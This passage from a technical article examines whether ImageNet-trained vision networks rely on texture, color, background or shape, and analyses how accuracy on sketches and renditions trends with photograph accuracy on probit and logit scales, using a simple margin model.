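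The training objective had a smaller effect. Hermann and colleagues tried training networks without class labels. Training ResNet-50 to predict how far a picture had been rotated raised its shape bias from 21.9% to 32.3%, perhaps because textures such as fur look much the same at any angle. SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar representations to altered versions of the same picture, reached 37.0%. However, ordinary training with labels and the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the increase probably came from the alterations.

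Architecture affected shape bias less than one might expect. One network replaced convolution with attention, which weights nearby positions according to their content. Its shape bias was 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the convolutional version. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system had shape biases ranging from 14.9% to 36.7%.

ImageNet's choice of classes probably contributes to the reliance on texture too. It includes 116 breeds of dog, and telling similar breeds apart often requires looking closely at the coat. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) compared a standard network with a version whose filters cover a wider area, which encourages the use of shape. The researchers retrained only the last layer of each network for every new set of pictures. The wide-filter version did better on sketches (57.6%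 against 54.5%) and silhouettes (95.0% against 92.9%), but much worse on dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%). Spreading out the filters may make any fine detail harder to detect, so texture may not account for all of this 26.5-point loss. Still, a network that ignored texture would do worse on ImageNet. Labels can't be the whole explanation, though, because the networks that Hermann and colleagues trained without them also preferred texture.

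Networks trained on photographs can carry a good deal of information about shape that their answers don't reflect. Hermann and colleagues froze trained networks and fitted a linear classifier to the activity in their hidden layers to test whether it could recover the shape class of a cue-conflict image, such as a cat shape with elephant texture. From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, it recovered the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. From a late layer of ResNet-50, it recovered the shape 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9% of the time. In both networks, shape was harder to recover closer to the output.

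### Color

Color seems to matter much less, since the networks scored high on Geirhos and colleagues' greyscale images of objects. But the categories made that test easy, because cars, chairs and bottles come in many colors, so color does little to identify them.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on photographs with their natural backgrounds. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 92% of its accuracy in greyscale, and people kept nearly all of theirs. Removing color lowered accuracy less than smoothing away texture in 77.6% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With shape and texture removed and only color left, accuracy fell almost to zero.

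These results are specific to everyday photographs. Networks that Burgert and colleagues trained on medical images lost much more performance when the images were converted to greyscale, presumably because the color of stained tissue or skin helps with diagnosis.

Color also complicates the cue-conflict test, because style transfer copies a texture's colors along with its pattern. A cat given an elephant's skin texture, for example, becomes grey as well as wrinkled. Some of the measured reliance on texture may therefore be reliance on color, which would fit with Hermann and colleagues' finding that distorting colors in training increased shape bias.

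### Background

To measure the role of backgrounds, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 got these scores:

| Picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.2% |
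| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% |
| Background alone, object covered up | 17.8% |

Random guessing would give 11.1%. Accuracy fell by 20 points, from 96.2% to 76.3%, but 14 of those points were lost even when the new background came from the right class. Rough edges and other traces of cutting and pasting presumably cause much of that loss. The remaining 6 points are the better estimate of the effect of a misleading background. Silhouettes present the same difficulty, but this experiment had same-class backgrounds as a control for it.

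In the study's most quoted results, Xiao and colleagues searched many backgrounds for the worst case and, for 87.5% of the objects, found at least one that made a network name the background's class instead of the object's. They also report that a network needed the background to classify 35% of the photographs correctly. This figure counts every photograph that the network got right in the original but wrong with the object pasted onto a random background, so it includes errors caused by the pasting itself. It also comes from a network trained only on the nine broad classes, and such networks depend more on backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained that way lost 14.3 points from misleading backgrounds, compared with 6.0 for the one trained on ImageNet, and got 43.6% right from the background alone. Neither ImageNet's finer classes nor its larger number of pictures explained much of the difference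 when Xiao and colleagues tested them.

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be better at classifying images from the background alone, but were less easily misled by a background from the wrong class. Sketches usually have a blank background, which contains no cues for a wrong class. Apart from any effect of blank paper being unfamiliar to a network, losing the background probably lowers accuracy by less than 6 points on these broad classes. It is therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop on sketches.

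### Is the texture bias real?

Burgert and colleagues dispute the usual conclusion from the cue-conflict experiment, raising three objections to its design. First, the texture pictures also contain shapes, since a "bottle texture" is a crowd of small bottles. Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the entire image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Third, people answered by clicking on icons that looked like silhouettes, which may have biased them toward choosing by shape.

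In one experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with a conflicting texture and left the background white. People still preferred shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker, which supports the objection about the background. The effect of the icons is harder to assess because all the groups of people used them.

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a different test. They weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid of square tiles and shuffled them. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up parts such as heads and wheels, which they call local shape. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges. Twenty people took part and chose from written category names. These are the shares of original accuracy that remained:

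| Observer | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce the dependence.

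This suppression test measures whether a network can classify images without a given cue, whereas the cue-conflict test measures which cue the network follows when two cues disagree. The toy classifier that weights texture twice as heavily as shape always follows texture when they conflict, so its shape bias is zero, yet it still classifies silhouettes correctly from shape alone.

That difference alone can't reconcile the two sets of results. Suppose texture and shape each contribute some evidence, and the network needs evidence above some threshold to be right. If the network follows texture when the two conflict, texture must contribute more evidence than shape, so texture alone is enough whenever shape alone is. Removing texture should then reduce accuracy at least as much as removing shape, but Burgert and colleagues found the opposite. If this simple model is even roughly right, either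 "texture" and "shape" must refer to different things in the two experiments, or the experimenters removed different amounts of them.

The smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape, according to the measures Burgert and colleagues used to check their method. The 80% result therefore comes from a mild treatment and the 28% result from a severe one.

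Shuffling also adds straight seams between tiles. As a control, the experimenters drew the seams onto unshuffled photographs. With a 4-by-4 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 81% of its accuracy with seams alone and 55% with real shuffling. With an 8-by-8 grid, it kept 54% and 7%. The seams, which also interrupt some contours, might thus account for up to half of the damage, but the shuffling itself clearly does further harm.

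Shuffling can also break up texture. The tiles of a 6-by-6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of 33-pixel windows fall entirely within one tile, compared with nearly two-thirds of 9-pixel windows. Shuffling would therefore cut up most of a BagNet's 33-pixel patches, even though that network can't use global shape. This hardly matters where neighboring tiles show the same fur, but a window that covers both fur and sofa no longer contains a clean sample of either. Burgert and colleagues' measures put texture preservation at 100%, but they cap the score there, so they can't reflect detail that the seams add.

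Some of their evidence is stronger. Shuffling did unusually little harm to accuracy on classes such as corn, zebra, spider's web, guacamole and stone wall, which are mostly pattern, as one would expect if shuffling mainly damages shape. It also did more harm than smoothing in 88% of ImageNet's classes. But over all 1,000 classes the network kept on average only 62% of its accuracy after smoothing, well below the 80% in the 16-category test. That test used the photographs that a ResNet-50 had recognized most confidently, and it didn't require the network to distinguish between similar classes, such as breeds of retriever.

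Kim and colleagues criticize both tests and offer a third. They show shape and texture in separate pictures, using ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry. They measure how high the network ranks the correct class for each kind of picture. ResNet-50 was almost perfectly balanced, with a texture preference of 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But they picked classes and pictures in which networks and people could recognize the cues, and they aimed for cues of similar strength. Balance on such a set shows that ResNet-50 can use either cue when it is clear, but not which cue it would follow if one picture combined the shape of an hourglass with the texture of a strawberry.

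They also object that the cue-conflict test restricts answers to a few categories. But this restriction made the networks look less inclined toward texture, which seems to support the texture account. With all 1,000 labels allowed, the ImageNet-trained convolutional networks they tested named the shape class for 4% of the cue-conflict images on average and the texture class for 21%. With restricted labels, the figures were 20% and 30%.

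Much of the dispute is about whether local features should count as shape. Burgert and colleagues count an eye or a beak as shape, but a BagNet can use either one without knowing where it is on the animal. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests whether networks use the arrangement of the parts. Each pair of generated pictures contains the same 16 square tiles, which form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network scores only if it names both animals correctly, and guessing among the nine categories would succeed about 1% of the time. A transformer trained on labeled photographs scored 24%, while a SigLIP model with almost the same ImageNet accuracy scored 78%. BagNets scored near chance. Training on stylized images raised shape bias considerably but had little or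 no effect on this score, so a higher shape bias is not good evidence that a network has learned how the parts of an object fit together.

The best-supported claim is that standard ImageNet-trained networks rely heavily on small regions of the image and use the overall arrangement less than people do. The results from BagNets, cue-conflict images and tile experiments are all compatible with this claim. It is much less settled whether those small regions count as texture or as local shape, and "texture bias" is a fair description only of the results on cue-conflict images.

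The networks' reliance on local shape makes it more puzzling that they have particular trouble with edge drawings, which keep the contours of eyes, beaks and wheels. One possible reason is that a contour in a photograph is usually a border between two surfaces that differ in brightness or color, while in a drawing it is a thin dark line with white on both sides. A network that relies on local shape could therefore fail to recognize the same shape when it is drawn in lines.

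## Are the trend lines for sketches and renditions really shallow?

Taori and colleagues singled out one unusual test set and wrote that on most other shifted test sets "later models make slow progress on closing the gap." For drawings, people often describe this as a shallow trend line. "Shallow" can mean that the line is *low*, so every network loses a lot of accuracy whatever the slope, or that it is *flat*, so better accuracy on photographs brings little improvement on drawings. Or the networks may all score so close to zero on drawings that any line through their scores would look flat in percentages.

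For networks trained on photographs, the lines are certainly low and probably somewhat flat on the probit scale. But the networks scatter so much around these lines that the slopes are poorly known. Two imaginary lines show why lowness and flatness are easy to confuse:

| In-distribution accuracy | Low line (probit slope 1, intercept −1.5) | Flat line (probit slope 0.5, intercept −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
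| 15.9% | 0.6% | 15.9% |
| 50.0% | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 84.1% | 30.9% | 50.0% |
| 97.7% | 69.1% | 69.1% |

Between the first two rows, the low line gains 6 points and the flat line gains 15. Between the last two, the low line gains 38 and the flat line gains 19. Someone who tested only weak networks and plotted percentages would therefore mistake the low line for the flat one, and vice versa.

### Two pairs of networks

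In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs and trained CLIP-style models on the image-text pairs. Six versions differed in how much of the text they used and whether a filter removed non-English captions. Their scores were very low, ranging from 15.7% on ImageNet and 1.1% on ImageNet-Sketch for the weakest to 31.5% and 2.7% for the strongest.

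In percentages, the slope between these two is 1.6/15.8, or 0.10, so ten more points on photographs go with one more point on sketches. On the probit scale it is

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.027)-\Phi^{-1}(0.011)}{\Phi^{-1}(0.315)-\Phi^{-1}(0.157)}=\frac{-1.927+2.290}{-0.482+1.007}\approx 0.69.$$

With the logit, which Taori and colleagues use, the slope is 1.01. The same four numbers can therefore make the line look nearly flat, moderately flat or not flat at all, depending on the scale. Probit and logit values are almost proportional in the middle of the range, so the choice between them rarely matters. They diverge near 0% and 100%, and 1.1% is close enough to 0% for the choice to matter.

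Stray photographs also distort scores this low. If the two models did as well on the 4.9% of ImageNet-Sketch that is natural images as they do on ImageNet, those images would contribute 0.8 of the weaker model's 1.1 points and 1.5 of the stronger model's 2.7. Accuracy on the remaining sketches would then be about 0.3% for the weaker model and 1.2% for the stronger, and the probit slope would be 0.85. As with AlexNet, the true correction is probably smaller, but a score of 1% on this test set is weak evidence of how well a model recognizes sketches.

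The opposite result comes from two networks that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on ImageNet-R. Going from ResNet-50 to the deeper ResNet-152 lowered the error on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes from 7.9% to 6.8%, and the error on renditions from 63.9% to 58.7%. In accuracies, the probit slope is

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(0.413)-\Phi^{-1}(0.361)}{\Phi^{-1}(0.932)-\Phi^{-1}(0.921)}=\frac{-0.220+0.356}{1.491-1.412}\approx 1.7.$$

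The slope is 4.7 in percentages and 1.4 with the logit, so this line is steep on every scale.

However, a line through only two models passes through both exactly, so it doesn't show how far other models would fall from it. The 1.1-point improvement on photographs is also small enough for chance to matter. The 200 classes have 10,000 validation photographs in total. If we guess that exactly one of the two networks was right on 5% of those, the margin of error on the improvement would be about 0.4 points. That alone would allow probit slopes from about 1.2 to 2.9.

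### Lines through more models

Published slopes for these test sets are hard to find. Taori and colleagues plotted ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch with fitted lines, but their discussion of the plots gives no slope, intercept or r². *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports a fit on the logit scale, with a slope of 0.76, an intercept of −1.49 and a correlation of 0.99, but it is for accuracy averaged over several shifted ImageNet test sets. An average can follow a line more closely than the individual sets do, so the high correlation doesn't mean that accuracy on sketches follows one.

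One can also fit a line to published accuracies. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, list scores for six networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, two sizes of vision transformer, ConvNeXt and Swin. The researchers had retrained the last layer of each. ImageNet accuracy ranges from 69.4% to 83.1%, and ordinary least squares gives these lines, with ImageNetV2, the new photographs of Recht and colleagues, for comparison:

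| Test set | Slope, percentages | Intercept | R² | Slope, probit | Intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.15 | −24.1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | −0.33 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.66 | −24.7 | 0.77 | 0.63 | −1.11 | 0.74 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.70 | −15.2 | 0.62 | 0.56 | −0.70 | 0.60 |

R² is the share of the variance in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. The probit intercept is the line's height at 50% ImageNet accuracy. Converted back to percentages, the three intercepts are 37%, 13% and 24%, so the lines for sketches and renditions are clearly low. Their probit slopes are also well below 1, while the slope for ImageNetV2 is close to 1.

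The ImageNetV2 row lets us check the method. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fitted a line to 50 ImageNet networks on the probit scale and got a slope of 0.946, an intercept of −0.309 and an R² of 0.997. Six networks are therefore enough to recover the ImageNetV2 line almost exactly, because nearly all networks lie close to it.

They are not enough for sketches. The next table shows how the probit slopes change when the weakest network is left out, or when AlexNet is added with the scores reported earlier (56.5% on ImageNet, 44.0% on ImageNetV2 and 12.0% on ImageNet-Sketch):

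| Networks in the fit | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, without ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| All six | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| All six and AlexNet | 0.92 | 0.82 | no score |

A single network can change the sketch slope from 0.27 to 0.63, or from 0.63 to 0.82. One unusual network affects the slope less when the networks span a wider range of ImageNet accuracy, so 0.82 is the most trustworthy of the three sketch slopes. It is only slightly below the 0.92 for ImageNetV2.

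The six models of Fang and colleagues cover a much lower accuracy range and give similar results, with probit slopes of 0.90 for ImageNetV2, 0.79 for ImageNet-Sketch and 0.51 for ImageNet-R. In both groups of models, the lines for ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are shallower than the line for the new photographs in ImageNetV2. This is the best evidence that the lines are shallow as well as low, but for sketches it depends on the scale. On the logit scale, the six models have a sketch slope of about 1.16.

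Stylized ImageNet is harder to assess. Taori and colleagues included a stylized test set among their synthetic shifts but report only how effective robustness on it correlates with effective robustness on other sets. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) uses a 16-class version. Random guessing would score 6.25% on that version and 0.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the lower end of any trend line would level off at a much higher accuracy. Slopes from the two sets would therefore not be comparable, and it is still unknown whether the line for stylized images is shallow.

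### It matters how the network got better

The slope is 1.7 between two ResNets but only about 0.6 across six networks, partly because the same gain on photographs can come with very different gains on renditions.

The standard ResNet-50 gets 76.1% on ImageNet and 36.1% on ImageNet-R. Making it deeper, as ResNet-152, adds 2.2 points on ImageNet and 5.2 on ImageNet-R. The ResNet-50 in the table of Shi, Gare and colleagues evidently comes from a better training recipe, because it gets 79.5% on ImageNet, 3.4 points above the standard version. Yet it gets only 36.5% on ImageNet-R, a gain of 0.4 points. Relative to the standard ResNet-50, the probit slope is therefore about 1.9 for the added depth and 0.1 for the new recipe.

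Comparing smaller and larger models of the same family often gives a steep line. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) reports scores for DINOv2, a family of image models trained on a separate collection of 142 million images before a final layer was fitted on ImageNet. From the small to the large model, accuracy rises from 81.2% to 86.3% on ImageNet, from 40.2% to 59.4% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 53.4% to 74.6% on ImageNet-R. The probit slopes are 2.3 for ImageNet-Sketch and 2.8 for ImageNet-R. These results show that a small gain on photographs can come with a large gain on drawings, but because of the extra training images, we can't infer the slope for networks trained only on ImageNet.

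A single trend line fitted to many families averages over such differences. It can help predict the score of a typical new network, but not the effect of a particular change to a network.

### Which photographs go on the horizontal axis?

Researchers plot accuracy on ImageNet-R against accuracy on photographs from either its 200 classes or all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The choice makes a large difference to the slope when accuracy is in percentages. From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, accuracy on photographs rises 1.1 points for the 200 classes but 2.2 points for all 1,000 (76.1% to 78.3% in the testbed of Taori and colleagues). Accuracy on renditions rises 5.2 points, so the slope is 4.7 using the 200 classes and 2.4 using all 1,000.

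On the probit scale, the two slopes are 1.7 and 1.9. The 200 classes are easier to tell apart, which pushes accuracy toward 100% and shrinks the differences between networks. The probit transform expands those differences again. It won't always work this well, because a network might improve mainly at distinguishing dog breeds, many of which are missing from the 200 classes.

Taori and colleagues matched the classes for ImageNet-R, and two of their effective robustness values each give a point on their trend line. A ResNet-50 trained with two kinds of heavy image distortion scored 46.8% on ImageNet-R, 10.2 points above the line. At this network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs, which Hendrycks and colleagues give as 92.0%, the line is therefore at 36.6%. Another network scored 57.8%, 7.5 points above the line, so the line is at 50.3% for that network's accuracy on photographs.

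Between these two networks, accuracy on renditions rises by 13.7 points. Accuracy on photographs can rise by at most 8 points, from 92% to 100%, so the average slope in percentages must be at least 1.7. The line is therefore not shallow in percentages, and on matched classes, better networks in this range lose fewer points on renditions than weaker ones do. Whether the line counts as flat on the probit scale depends on the second network's exact accuracy on photographs of the 200 classes, because the slope would be about 1.5 at 95%, 1 at 96.0% and about 0.7 at 97%.

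ImageNet-Sketch has all 1,000 classes, so this problem doesn't arise. The gap did grow there across the six networks, from 49.7 points for ResNet-18 to 52.8 for Swin.

### Straight on which scale, and how far?

The averaged fit from *Interpreting CLIP* has a logit slope of 0.76 throughout, but in percentages its slope more than quadruples between 50% and 90% ImageNet accuracy:

| ImageNet accuracy | Predicted average shifted accuracy | Slope in percentages at that point |
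|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 0.46 |
| 76% | 35% | 0.95 |
| 90% | 54% | 2.1 |

Some evidence suggests that the points for sketches don't follow a straight line on the transformed scale either. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) compared nearly 1,000 models and describes performance on ImageNet-Sketch as "not linear". Across its suite of shifted test sets as a whole, classifiers trained on class labels did better at very high ImageNet accuracy than the logit line predicted. A line fitted to older, weaker networks would therefore be too flat for newer ones. However, the collection includes all the models that Taori and colleagues tested, and several of the most accurate of those were trained on hundreds of millions of extra images. The upward bend may reflect those models' training data as well as their accuracy.

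A good fit is also weak evidence for any particular scale. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) found that, for 66 ImageNet models, two straight segments in plain percentages fitted almost exactly as well as one probit line, with R² values of 0.997 and 0.998. The results for sketches scatter more widely around their trend line, so they can't establish which scale is right either.

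The way a test set was built can also bend the trend line. The exception Taori and colleagues had in mind was ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, and for more accurate networks, each additional point on ImageNet brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Nobody selected the pictures in ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch this way, so any bend there needs a different explanation.

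### How well does any line fit?

The fits for sketches and renditions are looser than the R² of 0.996 that Miller and colleagues got for ImageNetV2, and they depend on which models go into them. Shi, Gare and colleagues tested 75 models in percentages: 36 that had learned from ImageNet's class labels and 39 that had learned from images with text, as CLIP does. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, used the logit scale. They trained models on ImageNet, on a collection of images with captions, or on a mixture of the two. The captioned collection was either YFCC, which comes from Flickr, or LAION, which comes from the wider web. These are the R² values:

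| Models in the fit | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 trained on ImageNet labels | 0.996 | 0.824 | 0.801 |
| 39 trained on images with text | 0.996 | 0.860 | 0.851 |
| All 75 | 0.962 | 0.075 | 0.020 |
| 103 trained on ImageNet, YFCC or both | 0.990 | 0.928 | 0.879 |
| 107 trained on ImageNet, LAION or both | 0.992 | 0.281 | 0.216 |

ImageNet accuracy predicts sketch accuracy fairly well within either of the first two groups, but hardly at all in the combined group. A ResNet-50 with 73.3% on ImageNet gets 23.5% on sketches, while a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder gets 57.9% on ImageNet and 33.2% on sketches. A line through those two points would slope downward. Each group has its own rising line, and the CLIP-style line is much higher, so a single line fitted to both groups is not a useful estimate of the slope within either.

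Mixing models trained on different data hardly affects the trend line on ImageNetV2. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* similarly found that the choice of training images moved CLIP models up or down relative to the line on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch but barely moved them on sets of natural photographs. A trend line for renditions therefore applies to only one kind of training data.

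R² can be low even when errors are small, because it compares the errors with the spread of the scores. In the YFCC group, predictions were off by an average of 1.56 points for ImageNet-Sketch, nearly the same as the 1.44 points for ImageNetV2, so the lower R² for sketches may reflect a narrower spread of scores. The average error for ImageNet-R was 2.55 points. In the LAION group, the average errors were 7.90 points for sketches and 9.23 for renditions, so the fit there is poor.

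Both studies found predictors that fit the combined group of models better than ImageNet accuracy alone. Shi, Carlini and colleagues predicted shifted accuracy from in-distribution accuracy on both ImageNet and held-out LAION images, which raised R² to 0.937 for sketches and 0.982 for renditions. Shi, Gare and colleagues replaced ImageNet accuracy with a measure of how severe a network's ImageNet mistakes are, based on a hierarchy of classes in which calling an ostrich a flamingo is a smaller mistake than calling it a lion. Across all 75 models, this measure gave an R² of 0.816 for sketches and 0.779 for renditions. Among the 36 networks trained on ImageNet labels, it did slightly worse than plain accuracy, so its advantage is in comparing models trained in different ways.

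Baek and colleagues proposed a way to estimate a trend line without labels on the shifted images. For many pairs of networks, they measured how often the two gave the same answer on ordinary images and on shifted ones, then plotted these two rates against each other. Where accuracies followed a tight line (an R² of at least 0.95), agreement followed nearly the same line. For ImageNetV2, the slope was 0.972 for agreement and 0.946 for accuracy. They don't report slopes for sketches or renditions.

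Shi, Gare and colleagues tested the agreement method on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. For the 36 networks trained on ImageNet labels, they measured the prediction error after rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1. On ImageNet-Sketch, the two versions of the method had average errors of 0.427 and 0.182, compared with 0.099 for a line fitted to labeled results. On ImageNet-R, the errors were 0.313 and 0.092, compared with 0.108. They used this rescaling instead of Baek and colleagues' probit transform, which may have put the method at a disadvantage. But the correlation between the accuracies also falls short of the 0.95 that Baek and colleagues require, so agreement between networks is not a dependable substitute for labeled drawings.

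## Why would losing a cue flatten the line?

For networks trained on ImageNet, most estimates of the probit slope on sketches and renditions fall below 1, though none is precise. Lost cues could explain this. If a network gets better at photographs by recognizing fur more accurately, that improvement doesn't help on a drawing without fur, so its accuracy rises less on drawings than on photographs. To calculate how flat the line should be, we need a simple model.

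### Two clouds of points

Miller and colleagues propose such a model. It has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and an image is just a list of d numbers, x. The images of each class scatter around a central point by the same amount in every direction:

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu y,\ \sigma^2 I).$$

This gives two round clouds, centered at μ and −μ. The shifted images form two round clouds as well, with a different center and a different amount of noise:

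$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma.$$

Here α is the fraction of the class signal that remains after the shift, so α = 0.7 means that 30% is lost. Δ is a random direction, β is how far the centers move in that direction, and γ is the factor by which the noise grows.

A linear classifier multiplies the d numbers by weights θ, adds them up and answers with the sign of the total. For images of class +1, the total has mean θ·μ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, so

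$$\mathrm{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\|\theta\|\,\sigma}\right).$$

The fraction in parentheses is the classifier's margin, the distance from the class center to the decision boundary in units of noise. The probit transform undoes Φ, so on a probit axis we read off the margin itself. The same calculation for the shifted images gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}') = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

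The shift multiplies every classifier's margin by α/γ, however good the classifier is, and that is why the points line up with slope α/γ. The last term differs between classifiers, but it is usually tiny. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. Theorem 1 turns this into a bound. If the classifier doesn't depend on Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

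$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}') - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

Miller and colleagues simulated this with d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ ≈ 0.03. The bound for those values is 0.14 probit units at 95% probability. A classifier with 84.1% accuracy on the original images should get about 75.8% on the shifted ones, and it will rarely fall outside 71% to 80%. The linear classifiers in the simulation followed the line, and so did nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests, which the theorem doesn't cover.

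### Taking one cue away

In Theorem 1, the shift shrinks the whole class signal by the same factor. Removing texture instead eliminates one part of the signal and leaves another intact. The following example uses made-up numbers to show the consequences.

Suppose a network decides between two classes by adding a shape margin of 0.5, a texture margin of 1.5 and random noise of size 1. It is right whenever the total is positive. On photographs its accuracy is Φ(2), or 97.7%. Without texture it is Φ(0.5), or 69.1%. If texture favors the right class in half of the pictures and the wrong class in the other half, accuracy is the average of Φ(2) and Φ(−1). If texture always favors the wrong class, it is Φ(−1). A weaker network has the same margins but twice the noise:

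| | Photographs | Texture absent | Texture random | Texture always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 1 | 97.7% | 69.1% | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Noise 2 | 84.1% | 59.9% | 57.5% | 30.9% |
| Probit slope | | 0.25 | −0.02 | −0.5 |

With texture absent, the slope is 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5) = 0.25, the remaining cue's share of the margin. With random texture, the line is nearly flat, and over a wider range it becomes a curve. Accuracy rises from 50% for very noisy networks to a peak of 58%, then falls back toward 50% as the noise disappears, because a noiseless network always follows texture, which is right half the time. With 1,000 classes, the texture of a random painting seldom supports any class strongly, so Stylized-ImageNet probably behaves more like the "absent" column than this two-class example suggests.

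*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a misleading cue. Shape determined the label, while color agreed with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. As p rose from 0.5 to 0.98, training accuracy climbed toward 99% and test accuracy fell to 14%. A predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% on both. The plotted points come from different training sets, so they don't form a trend line in the usual sense.

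### It depends on what improves

The networks in the example differ only in noise, and real networks surely differ in other ways. Take the weaker network, whose margins are 0.25 and 0.75 when measured in its own noise, and raise its accuracy on photographs to 97.7% by three routes:

| | Shape margin | Texture margin | Photographs | Texture absent | Texture always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
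| Weaker network | 0.25 | 0.75 | 84.1% | 59.9% | 30.9% |
| Less noise | 0.50 | 1.50 | 97.7% | 69.1% | 15.9% |
| Better use of texture only | 0.25 | 1.75 | 97.7% | 59.9% | 6.7% |
| Better use of shape only | 1.25 | 0.75 | 97.7% | 89.4% | 69.1% |

With texture absent, the probit slopes are 0.25 for less noise, 0 for better use of texture and 1 for better use of shape. The general rule is

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{added shape margin}}{\text{added total margin}}.$$

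So heavy reliance on texture lowers the line but doesn't by itself flatten it. The slope depends on which cues networks get better at using. If they all relied on texture but improved only in their use of shape, the line would have a slope of 1.

The rule also implies scatter, because networks that improved in different ways will lie on different lines. This fits the trends for sketches and renditions, which are looser than the trend for the new photographs in ImageNetV2. The rule could also explain why a better training recipe for ResNet-50 gained almost nothing on ImageNet-R. The gain from making the ResNet deeper is harder to explain. Its probit slope was about 1.9, and under this rule a slope above 1 requires the texture margin to shrink while the total margin grows. Geirhos and colleagues found a preference for texture in much deeper networks too, so depth probably did not reduce the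 use of texture that much.

### The missing intercept

Theorem 1 seems to conflict with the ImageNet results. With two classes, a margin of zero means 50% accuracy on both sets, so the line must pass through the point where both accuracies are 50%. But according to the lines fitted to six ImageNet networks, a network with 50% accuracy on ImageNet would score 13% on sketches and 24% on renditions.

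Much of the discrepancy could come from the number of classes. Suppose, in another made-up example, that a network gives each of 1,000 classes a score with independent noise of size 1, and that the right class has a lead L over all the others. To win, the right class must beat the luckiest of its 999 rivals, whose noise averages about 3.24. A lead of 3.24 is therefore only enough to be right about half the time. Accuracy is roughly

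$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{L-3.24}{1.06}\right),$$

where 1.06 combines the noise in the right class's score with the smaller variation in the best rival's score. If only a share r of the lead survives in a drawing, then

$$z_{\text{drawings}} \approx r\,z_{\text{photographs}} - 3.06\,(1-r).$$

A single number now determines both the slope and the intercept, so the intercept can be calculated from the slope. For sketches, the measured slope of 0.63 gives an intercept of −1.13, close to the measured −1.11.

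In this formula, a network that guesses at random on photographs also guesses at random on drawings. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) derives the same property for a two-class model and notes that earlier experiments had found trend lines meeting at random-guess accuracy.

The close match for the intercept is partly luck, because the slope changes a great deal with the choice of networks. A better check is to calculate r separately for several networks trained on ImageNet's photographs. The two caption-trained models are the weakest and strongest of the six that Fang and colleagues trained:

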